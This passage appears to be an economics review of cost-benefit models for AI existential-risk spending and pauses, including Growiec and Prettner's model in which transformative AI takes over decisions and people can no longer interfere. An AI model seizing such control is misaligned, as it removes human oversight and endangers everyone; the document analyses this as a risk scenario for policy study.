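| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

The last row adds a future generation the same size as the present one, with lives worth twice as much because they have yet to begin. The other rows count only people already alive.

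Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share of the risk from 0% to 100%, and the effectiveness of spending from 0% to 99%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4%, and allowing risks of up to 10% raised it to 20.7%.

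These results come from a March 2025 draft. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), reaches the same main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, but places the danger in "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones repeated the average of about 8% and put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

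### Counting all ten years of spending

The recommended shares seem too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline, society spends 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total, to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is worth 120 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.4 years of consumption, about a quarter of what it costs.

The discrepancy arises because the model compares the value of life, measured in years of consumption, with one year of spending, although the spending continues for ten. Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. At a 1% risk, the best amount to spend is then zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best share of GDP to spend is 8.3% at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk, which Jones reports for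 risks of 0.5% and 1%.

The same correction reduces the 1.8% from the spending rule to about 0.18% of GDP a year over a decade. In the simulations, some spending would be justified in only about 15% of the runs. Counting a future generation matters more than before, since it raises the best share to spend at a 1% risk from zero to about 5%.

Jones's simplest calculation takes the $100,000 that each person would pay to avoid a 1% risk and spreads it over twenty years, which comes to more than 5% of GDP a year. This is an upper limit because it assumes the spending would remove the whole risk.

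### How effective is safety spending?

Nobody has measured ξ, and Jones had no evidence for the baseline value of one half or the wide range used in the simulations. The table below shows how the best share of GDP to spend depends on ξ, with the other inputs at their baseline values. The shares in Jones's calculation are also the full-cost answers for a 10% risk.

| Removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP (ξ) | Jones's calculation, 1% risk | Full cost, 1% risk | Full cost, 5% risk |
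|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.5% | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0 | 8.3% |
| 30% | 13.6% | 0 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Society needs less spending when that spending is very effective, so the best share to spend rises at first as effectiveness (ξ) falls, then drops quickly. In Jones's calculation, the best share reaches zero when ξ is about 15%. With the full cost included, it reaches zero when ξ is about 28% if the risk is 5%, and about 81% if the risk is 1%.

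The form of the function also matters. It uses the same ξ at every level of spending, although society would presumably fund the most promising work first. Jones's baseline implies that an extra $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about one in nine million. In the model, the money is well spent if it lowers the chance by at least one in four million. A small budget could easily meet that threshold even if spending a whole year's GDP would be wasteful. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward" to justify $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP.

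Extra spending could also do harm. The model rules this out by never letting ξ fall below zero. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, noted that many people working to reduce the risk accuse one another of increasing it, and feared that spending $100 billion a year would leave the world worse off than spending nothing.

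The right amount to spend also depends heavily on what counts as safety spending. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari similarly doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect that pace. If the effective measures are mainly slowdowns, they reduce growth, and Jones's model leaves out this loss because it takes the path of GDP as given.

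### How large is the risk?

The size of the risk matters much more in the full-cost results, because a 1% risk justifies no spending in the baseline and a 5% risk justifies a great deal. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, published in 2024, found medians of 5% and 10%. Lashkari lists several reasons to doubt the answers, including overconfidence and the influence of question wording. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the leading association of AI researchers, who objected that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

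The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that the existential risk from AI was 10% over the next century, or about 1% a decade if spread evenly, which matches Jones's baseline. Ord reached 10% by combining a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrived. Anyone who accepts his 20% but expects human-level AI within ten years should put most of that risk in the coming decade.

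More recent opinions still differ widely. In 2025, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley put the existential risk from AI close to Ord's figure but expected advanced AI sooner. Gans met quite a few people at that year's conference who thought superintelligent AI had a good chance of killing everyone. But Chevalier, citing Growiec and Prettner, notes that some experts' estimates are as low as the odds of a catastrophic asteroid strike. NASA puts the chance of an impact that might cause civilization to collapse at about one in 700,000 a year.

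Even that tiny risk comes to one in 70,000 over a decade. At $10 million a life, removing it would be worth about $140 per American, or nearly $50 billion in all. In the 2026 interview, Jones similarly said that people don't need to believe in a 90% risk before acting, and that 1% is enough. A 1% risk does justify some spending, but whether it justifies spending 1% of GDP depends on how much the money would reduce the risk.

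### What the world spends now

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, used grant databases to estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column from 2025, calculated that this was 0.03% of the amount Jones said could be justified. An estimate based on grants probably misses most of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

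Funding has grown since then. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total. The running total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. Some of this money may go to other causes.

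Public and industry programmes are smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute says the Alignment Project, a research fund it runs, has raised £27 million in total. The leading AI developers and several philanthropists set up a joint fund in 2023 with just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Even if outside funding reached $1 billion in 2026, it would be only about 0.3% of the $310 billion that Jones discusses, which is roughly 1% of US GDP. Spending that much on a public problem has precedent, since Lashkari estimates that the US spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change. But Lashkari also estimated total US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP at the time, so Jones's minimum would have matched that total.

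### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that much more spending is justified even if future generations are given no weight. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and count only events that would kill at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for the three dangers gives a 17% risk over a century. For the average American, this means about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

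They propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range at the time, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the package's cost.

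These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If they also use the department's main value of life, $11.8 million, and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

Their optimism about effectiveness explains much of the difference from Jones's baseline. They assume the package reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so each $1 billion lowers it by about one in 400,000, compared with one in nine million for Jones. They defend this assumption with a thought experiment in which the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours. The thought experiment illustrates the assumption but doesn't provide evidence for it.

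The evidence is thinnest for AI. More than 90% of the listed costs are for preventing pandemics, with known measures such as better protective equipment, vaccine prototypes and wastewater monitoring. Shulman and Thornley argue that these measures would be worthwhile even if they only prevented another Covid. AI research and governance receive at most $10 billion, and the chapter doesn't estimate their effect separately. On the chapter's most cautious values, that $10 billion would still pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by only about one in 65,000.

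### Would voters accept it?

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving out future generations. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent vast numbers of future lives. A government that acted on this view would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Most people don't care enough about future generations to accept this, so no democratic government could keep such a policy in place.

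Cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for major regulations, is based on what citizens would pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley would also count what people would pay for moral reasons. If each American would give $5 a year to help civilization recover from a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but should not press the government to spend more than its citizens want.

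Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit. They argue that most of the best ways to reduce existential risk pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and that later measures achieve less because earlier ones have removed part of the danger. This argument is weaker if Gans is right that only a dramatic slowdown would work. Shulman and Thornley expect only a longtermist government to adopt expensive measures such as paying researchers not to develop dangerous technologies.

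Chevalier's evidence on asteroids suggests that even the moderate policy would require governments to spend more than they usually do. Chevalier estimates that US spending of about $3 billion, counted generously, halved the risk from dangerous asteroids. Over ten years, this lowers the chance of an impact that would wipe out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,000 lives on average. The government therefore paid about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method implies. Yet asteroid defence is popular. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't do it.

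Chevalier offers two explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find it hard to judge whether spending on such small risks is adequate. The second seems more likely, given the popularity of asteroid defence. It would be an even greater obstacle for AI, because the probabilities are so uncertain. Low spending on asteroids is also weak evidence of what people want, as Millner argued. But it shows that a policy can be in citizens' interests, judged by the risks they accept at work, even if they don't demand it from their government.

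Another commenter on the forum post objected that charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000. If Shulman and Thornley's package saves 5 million lives worldwide on average, it costs about $80,000 per life, so a donor who wanted to save as many people as possible today should choose the charities. The objection doesn't undermine Shulman and Thornley's argument about governments, which routinely spend far more than $5,000 to save one of their own citizens.

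International cooperation could make more measures worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion project that would reduce the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it would cost more than the United States alone would gain, but a group of countries could share the cost. Chevalier warns that countries may instead let others pay, as most do with asteroid defence. If the United States restricted its own AI development, some might speed up their own to capture the economic gains, which would undo part of the reduction in risk.

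## Growiec and Prettner: tolerable risk when AI automates everything

In a 2024 paper, Jones assumed that AI raises growth to 10% a year. Growiec and Prettner allow for much faster growth, and for extinction that comes long after society has adopted the technology. In the April 2026 version of their paper, transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, raises growth to between 5% and 40% a year. They conclude that a society with η above 1 should develop such AI only if it is almost completely safe. That conclusion depends on a value of life far above any estimate based on people's choices.

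### How growth could reach 30%

Growiec and Prettner divide production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions and includes human thinking. Each is of little use without the other, so adding machines raises output little unless there is more thinking to direct them. As long as people have to do some of that thinking, growth depends on technology that makes each person more productive. Growiec and Prettner put this growth at 1.75% a year, based on historical data.

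Transformative AI removes the limit because computers can do all the cognitive work. Each new computer adds to both hardware and software, so output grows in step with the stock of computers and robots. Computing power has historically grown by 20% to 30% a year. Growiec and Prettner assume the economy could grow at that pace without running short of energy or other inputs.

They also argue that growth this fast requires an AI takeover, in which AI systems make the important decisions and people can no longer interfere. Otherwise, slow human decisions would hold the economy back. The model therefore compares a takeover with 1.75% growth. It omits a third option, in which people keep control of transformative AI and growth rises moderately. Including it would make a takeover somewhat less attractive.

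After a takeover, people survive only if the AI's goals are right from the start and stay right as circumstances change. Growiec and Prettner calculate p(doom), the overall chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, from four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong at the start, and that they go wrong later. If each is 50%, p(doom) is 19%. But the chance of doom once a takeover happens is 75%, and that is the figure to compare with the break-even risk, p*. An expert's p(doom) may be low only because they doubt that AI will ever take over.

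### How much risk is acceptable

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept, and don't try to estimate how large the risk is. The table shows p* for extinction at the moment of takeover, calculated from their formulas with ρ at 3%.

| Growth with AI | p* at η = 1 | p* at η = 1.5 | p* at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
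| 20% | 34.9% | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

At 30% growth, raising η from 1 to 1.5 reduces the acceptable risk p* from 45% to 0.28%, and an η of 2 reduces p* to about one in 87,000. The effect of patience also depends on η. If ρ falls from 3% to 0.2%, p* rises to 88% at η = 1, because the planner gives more weight to the distant future, when consumption will be very high. At η = 1.5, the same change in ρ reduces p* to 0.08%.

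In another scenario, extinction is certain but comes some years after the takeover. With 30% growth and ρ at 3%, the planner would accept this if people had at least 42 years left at η = 1, 196 years at η = 1.5 or 379 years at η = 2. The last two figures are the break-even risks expressed in years, because when η is above 1, utility in this model is so close to its ceiling that every year is worth about the same before discounting. At a ρ of 3%, the years after year 196 make up 0.28% of total welfare, so losing them for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything.

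Growiec and Prettner also consider a risk that rises as consumption grows. In one version, the yearly risk of extinction rises toward a limit. With the same growth and ρ, the highest limit the planner would accept is 1.7% a year at η = 1 and 0.009% a year at η = 1.5.

In the other version, the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, and Growiec and Prettner report that at η = 1.5 the planner would never develop AI. This can't be strictly true. As the risk shrinks towards zero, welfare approaches its level with safe AI, which is higher than without AI, so some small risk must be acceptable. With their inputs, the planner would accept a yearly risk that starts at no more than about 0.004%.

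### When welfare is infinite

Growiec and Prettner also try an η of 0.7, which makes utility grow 0.3 times as fast as consumption. In general, utility grows at a rate of (1−η)g. If that rate is at least ρ, each year adds at least as much to total welfare as the year before, even after discounting, so the total is infinite.

With 30% growth, utility rises by 9% a year, which is more than any ρ Growiec and Prettner consider, so welfare is infinite. Without AI, utility rises by about 0.5% a year, so welfare is finite if ρ is 1% or more. In that case, the planner would accept any one-time extinction risk short of certainty.

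At a ρ of 0.2%, welfare is infinite even without AI. For mounting risks, Growiec and Prettner mark these cases "no TAI", reasoning that people have no reason to risk welfare that is already infinite. But with 30% growth, welfare with AI is also infinite as long as the yearly risk stays below about 8.8%, so comparing the two totals can't show which choice is better. If we instead compare welfare up to some distant date, AI is better whenever the yearly risk is below about 8.5%. Their table gives the same limit at a ρ of 1%, where the comparison is valid, so the "no TAI" entries are not evidence for caution.

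### The value of life behind the results

In the model, utility from consumption c is (1 − c^(1−η))/(η−1), or log c at η = 1. Death and a life with one unit of consumption both have a utility of zero. Growiec and Prettner interpret that unit as the minimum a person needs to survive. The size of the unit therefore determines how much better life is than death. Jones instead set this difference by choosing the constant b to fit the value of life.

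Growiec and Prettner don't state the level of today's consumption they start from, but it can be worked out from their results for willingness to pay. At η = 1, people who pay to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction keep a share e^(−0.1ρW) of their consumption, where W is welfare with safe AI. With 30% growth and ρ at 3%, the paper gives this share as 0.125457, so W is 691.9. Growth contributes 0.3/ρ², or 333.3. The remaining 358.6 is ln(c)/ρ, where c is today's consumption, so ln(c) is 10.758 and c is 47,000 units.

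That is very close to average US consumption in dollars. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2024), in *Real personal consumption expenditures per capita*, puts it at $46,576 a year in early 2024, in 2017 dollars. One unit therefore appears to be a dollar a year, which is too little to live on.

Growiec and Prettner don't report the value of life that follows from this choice, so the figures below are a separate calculation from their formulas. The value of a life in years of consumption, v, is welfare without AI divided by the welfare from one extra year of today's consumption:

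v = W₀ × c₀^(η−1)

Here W₀ is welfare without AI and c₀ is 47,000. With ρ at 3%, W₀ is 378 and c₀^(η−1) is 1 when η = 1. They are 66.4 and 217 when η = 1.5, and 33.3 and 47,000 when η = 2.

| Risk aversion (η) | Implied v | p* in the model | p* if v is 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 14,000 | 0.28% | 18% |
| 2 | 1.6 million | 0.0012% | 9% |

The last column uses the value of life from Jones, with 30% growth and everything else unchanged. A higher η still lowers the acceptable risk, but raising η from 1 to 2 now lowers it by a factor of 7 rather than 39,000.

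At η = 2, the implied value of a life is about $88 billion if yearly consumption is $56,000. Someone who valued their life that highly could not accept everyday risks. An American has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of dying in a car accident each year. Avoiding that risk for one year would be worth about a week's consumption if v is 180, 1.4 years' consumption if v is 14,000, and more than 150 years' consumption if v is 1.6 million.

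The acceptable risk is so low because utility is already close to its ceiling. At η = 2, utility can never exceed 1, and with 47,000 units of consumption it is already 0.99998. Even infinite consumption would make a year of life only 0.002% better, compared with a sixth better in Jones's 2024 calibration.

Counting future generations, which Jones's 180 leaves out, could raise v by adding years of life, but it wouldn't make each year more valuable. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a single year of life is worth 11 years of consumption at η = 1, about 430 at η = 1.5 and 47,000 at η = 2, compared with about 6 in Jones's 2024 paper. With Jones's value and the same ρ, p* would be 59%, 16% and 8% respectively, close to the last column of the table.

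The unit could also be a more realistic subsistence level. If it were $1,000 a year instead of $1, today's consumption would be 47 units and p* would be 68%, 9% and 1.2%. The last figure is a thousand times the original but still well below 9%, because no single unit fits both facts at η = 2. For v to equal 180, life would have to stop being worth living at about a sixth of average US consumption, which is far above subsistence. A reader who accepts an η of 2 could therefore reasonably defend a p* between about 1% and 9%, but not a p* of 1 in 87,000.

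### What people would pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay to make AI safe if they couldn't stop it. They report figures only for η = 1, because at higher values people would give up almost everything. With 30% growth and ρ at 3%, people would pay about 87% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They would pay about 25% to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk of extinction fifty years later.

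These results depend much less on the unit of consumption. If v is 180, the two figures fall only to 77% and 19%. Willingness to pay also stays high when η is above 1. To remove just the 1% immediate risk, people would pay 14% of consumption at η = 1, 30% at η = 1.5 and 40% at η = 2. With the original unit, the last two figures would both be above 99%.

The percentages are so large partly because they apply to an economy that grows by 30% a year. People who gave up 87% of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years, and those who gave up 25% would be back in about one. When η is above 1, the payments in later decades barely reduce welfare, because people will be far richer by then.

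A government also can't treat these percentages as a research budget, because time and payments in the model both start at the takeover. Society would have to remove a risk of immediate extinction before then, when the economy would be much smaller. A more useful measure is the expected loss in years of today's consumption. If v is 180, a 1% risk of immediate extinction means an expected loss of 4.9 years at η = 1, 2.2 at η = 1.5 and 2.0 at η = 2. Jones's figure of 1.8 excludes the riches that survivors would enjoy.

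Growiec and Prettner argue that even people with a very low p(doom) should want to spend heavily. They associate the pair of 1% risks with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose p(doom) is below 0.01%, and note that people would still pay at least 10% of consumption to remove them. But those risks apply only after a takeover. In the scenario Growiec and Prettner invented to match LeCun's estimate, transformative AI has only a 0.5% chance of arriving and taking over. Before anyone knows whether that will happen, the expected loss is 200 times smaller, and removing it is worth about 0.14% of consumption instead of 25%.

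### Is too little spent on AI safety?

Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". They compare the large amounts people would pay with estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Funding has grown since, but it is still tiny compared with any of the willingness-to-pay percentages above.

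Growiec and Prettner advise caution about the numbers. Because they doubt that η should determine how much extinction risk humanity accepts, they would prefer a more general utility function that treats attitudes to risk separately. The model could then describe a society that is very cautious about extinction without assuming that extra wealth soon becomes almost worthless. They also cite evolutionary research suggesting that people should be more averse to a risk that everyone shares than to an equal risk that each person faces separately. Growth and the discount rate stay constant in the model, although both could change after a takeover.

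Growiec and Prettner count only the danger from an AI takeover. Including accidents and deliberate misuse by people would strengthen their case. They mention that AI might cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes, but leaving these benefits out of the calculations weakens their case, because in Jones's 2024 model longer lives raised the acceptable risk far more than growth did.

With the value of life corrected, the model no longer implies that AI must be almost perfectly safe when η is above 1. It still implies that safety is worth a great deal, but that doesn't show that society spends too little on it, because the model has no variable for how much risk a given amount of money removes.

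In the corrected model, with v at 180 and only American lives counted, an extra $1 billion is well spent if it lowers the chance of extinction at takeover by at least one in nine million when η = 1, or one in four million when η = 2.

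## How much AI growth a given cut in risk is worth

The break-even risk, p*, determines whether a society should adopt AI at all. Companies and governments more often have to decide whether to delay a model, slow down research or divert money to safety work. To do so, they need to know how much growth is worth giving up for AI that is somewhat less likely to kill everyone. The welfare formulas that Jones uses to calculate p* can be used to calculate this too.

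### The rule

Let W₀ be welfare without AI and W be welfare with perfectly safe AI. A one-time extinction risk of p costs p × W on average, because extinction destroys the whole of that future. The gain from AI is W − W₀. Since p* equals 1 − W₀/W, the gain is also p* × W. Dividing the loss by the gain gives

share of AI's gain worth giving up to remove the risk = p/p*

People would give up the entire welfare gain from AI-driven growth to remove a risk of p*. If p* is 10%, removing a 1% risk is worth a tenth of that gain, and so is cutting the risk from 3% to 2%.

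The rule holds for any utility function and discount rate, because these affect it only through p*. A society with a low p* gains little from growth compared with what it could lose, so it should give up much of that growth for a small cut in risk.

### A worked example

The example below is an original calculation that combines parts of the published models. It uses Jones's value of life (v) of 180 years of consumption and a time preference (ρ) of 3%. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it, and for now AI brings no medical benefits. With today's consumption set to 1 and the usual constant b added to utility, welfare at a growth rate of g is

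W(g) = b/ρ + g/ρ² when η = 1

W(g) = b/ρ − 1/(ρ + g) when η = 2

Choosing b so that welfare without AI equals 180 gives these results, in years of today's consumption.

| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant b | 4.7 | 6 |
| Welfare without AI | 180 | 180 |
| Welfare with safe AI | 268.9 | 192.3 |
| Gain from AI | 88.9 | 12.3 |
| Break-even risk, p* | 33% | 6.4% |
| p* with unlimited growth | 100% | 10% |

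Removing a 1% risk is therefore worth 1/33, or 3%, of AI's gain at η = 1, and 1/6.4, or 16%, at η = 2. At η = 2, removing that risk would be worth a tenth of the gain even if AI brought unlimited growth.

### One sacrifice in several units

Few people have an intuitive sense of how much 3% of a welfare gain is. The same sacrifice can be expressed as a lower growth rate, a delay during which growth stays at 2%, or a permanent percentage cut in consumption. Let L = p × W be the expected loss and g₀ the growth rate without AI.

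| Form of the sacrifice | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower growth rate | g − ρ²L | 1/[L + 1/(ρ+g)] − ρ |
| Delay in years | −ln(1 − p/p*)/ρ | −ln(1 − p/p*)/(ρ+g₀) |
| Share of consumption | 1 − exp(−ρL) | L/[L + 1/(ρ+g)] |

Each row of the next table describes, in four ways, the largest sacrifice that people would accept to remove the risk in the first column.

| Risk removed | η | Share of AI's gain | Growth instead of 10% | Delay | Share of consumption |
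|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.3% | 9.98% | 37 days | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 3% | 9.76% | 1.0 year | 7.8% |
| 5% | 1 | 15% | 8.8% | 5.5 years | 33% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.6% | 9.7% | 115 days | 2.4% |
| 1% | 2 | 16% | 7.4% | 3.4 years | 20% |
| 5% | 2 | 78% | 2.8% | 30 years | 56% |

At η = 1, people with these preferences are indifferent between accepting 9.76% growth instead of 10% and giving up 7.8% of consumption forever. The slower growth sounds negligible next to what would feel like a permanent, severe recession, but its effect builds up over time, leaving them 7.8% poorer after 33 years.

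A one-year delay and the tax both leave people about 8% poorer from then on, so a reader who finds the delay modest but the tax outrageous is reacting to the wording.

At η = 2, the growth rate is misleading in the other direction, because it makes the loss look larger than it is. Growth of 7.4% instead of 10% leaves people 73% poorer after fifty years than they would have been, but still about 40 times as rich as today. Being 148 times as rich instead would add very little to their welfare.

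The expected loss from a 1% risk is smaller at η = 2 (1.9 years of today's consumption) than at η = 1 (2.7 years), because the rich future that extinction would destroy is worth less. People still give up more growth at η = 2 because growth loses an even larger share of its value.

### How sensitive the answer is

The next table shows the longest delay worth accepting to remove a 1% risk when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

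| Assumption changed | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 year | 3.4 years |
| AI raises growth only to 4% | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| AI raises growth to 30% | 0.5 years | 2.5 years |
| v of 360 instead of 180 | 1.7 years | 7.2 years |
| ρ of 1% | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |
| ρ of 5% | 1.4 years | 4.0 years |

Time preference (ρ) hardly matters here, though it causes much trouble elsewhere in this literature. A higher ρ shrinks the gain from AI, so removing the risk is worth a larger share of that gain. But a higher ρ also increases the share lost with each year of waiting, and the two effects roughly cancel.

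The acceptable length of delay depends heavily on the value placed on life, and anyone who raises that value to include future generations should accept a longer delay. People who expect little economic growth from AI should be the most willing to wait.

### What a delay has to achieve

Turning the rule round gives a test for any proposed delay. Postponing the whole growth path by D years is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by at least

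p* × [1 − exp(−(ρ + (η−1)g₀)D)]

| Delay to the growth path | Cut in risk needed, η = 1 | Cut in risk needed, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.11 percentage points | 0.04 |
| 90 days | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 1 year | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 10 years | 8.6 | 2.5 |

If the risk is 5%, a six-week delay would have to remove about a fortieth of it to be worthwhile at η = 1, and less than a hundredth at η = 2. If the risk is only 1%, the same delay would have to remove about a ninth of it at η = 1, which is a large reduction to expect from six weeks.

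These thresholds apply when little risk remains after the delay. When a lot of risk remains, the thresholds are lower, because a delay lets people whom AI will kill live a little longer. If the risk starts at 5%, the six-week thresholds fall to 0.10 and 0.02 percentage points. At η = 2 and a risk above about 11%, a short delay raises welfare even if it makes AI no safer. But a risk that high is well above p*, so society would do even better by not adopting AI.

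### The delays now under discussion

Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, has started to delay its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks the odds of catastrophe depend on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In the terms used here, people can change p, so it is useful to know how much AI growth a given cut in p is worth.

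Amodei opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down. One proposal is a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it.

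The table gives the cost of delaying the whole economy's growth path, so those six weeks are not directly comparable with it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, as does all work at its competitors.

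This makes the delay less effective, but it also means that little growth is lost. If growth slips by the same two or three days, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 15,000 at η = 1, or one in 46,000 at η = 2. Six weeks of extra safety work at a leading company could plausibly do that. However, the work protects only against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic itself has said that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

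A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the weeks of the delay on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay barely slows growth and may barely reduce risk.

The waiting period would have a larger effect than its length suggests, because it would apply to one model after another. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second milestone is probably the better guide to growth. To justify a delay of that length, the waiting period would have to cut risk by 0.29 to 0.41 percentage points at η = 1, or by 0.09 to 0.13 at η = 2. Lifland stresses that the delay estimates are all medians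 of very wide distributions.

Lifland would go much further. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small without a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

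The table shows when the longer, ten-year slowdown is justified. At η = 1, someone who puts the risk at 5% can't justify waiting ten years, even if AI would then be perfectly safe, because the growth lost by waiting is worth more than a cut in risk of 5 percentage points. At η = 2, the same person can justify the wait if it makes AI perfectly safe. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could justify it at either value of η, if it removed enough of the risk.

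### If waiting makes AI no safer

Delaying AI may not make it any safer. This is a serious objection because nobody has measured how much safer AI becomes with each month of waiting. The calculation gives only the minimum reduction in risk needed to justify a delay.

Suppose each year of delay removes 10% of the remaining risk. At η = 1, further delay is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 7.5%, and at η = 2 only while it is above about 2.4%. If each year removes half of the remaining risk, these thresholds fall to about 1.4% and 0.4%. Unless the risk is above p*, slow progress on safety is therefore a reason to accept more risk at launch, because each year of delay reduces the risk by less.

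Houlden also used the extension of Jones's first model to study pauses. With the AI running, growth is 30% and the yearly extinction risk is 1%; otherwise growth is 2%. A six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause reduced welfare in most of the cases Houlden tried. It helped only when η was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. The biggest improvement was 3.27% of the discounted value of the future, and typical losses were around 0.4%.

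When Houlden let society choose the length of the pause, with each year of waiting lowering the yearly risk by 10% or 20%, the best choice was often not to pause at all. In other cases, the best pause could be long. In one it was five years, which cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and in another it was thirteen years, which cut it to 0.27%.

Some of those zeros may be wrong. In August 2025, Houlden announced an error in the code behind the table. The code looked for local optima instead of global ones, so it could settle on no pause when a short pause lowered welfare but a longer one would have raised it. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed, but the post still shows the old table, so the table isn't good evidence that pausing isn't worthwhile.

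Houlden also points out that pausing alone is unlikely to make AI safer, and that a pause should come with investment in safety. A delay without safety work only postpones the benefits of AI, at least if the risk is low enough for AI to be worth having.

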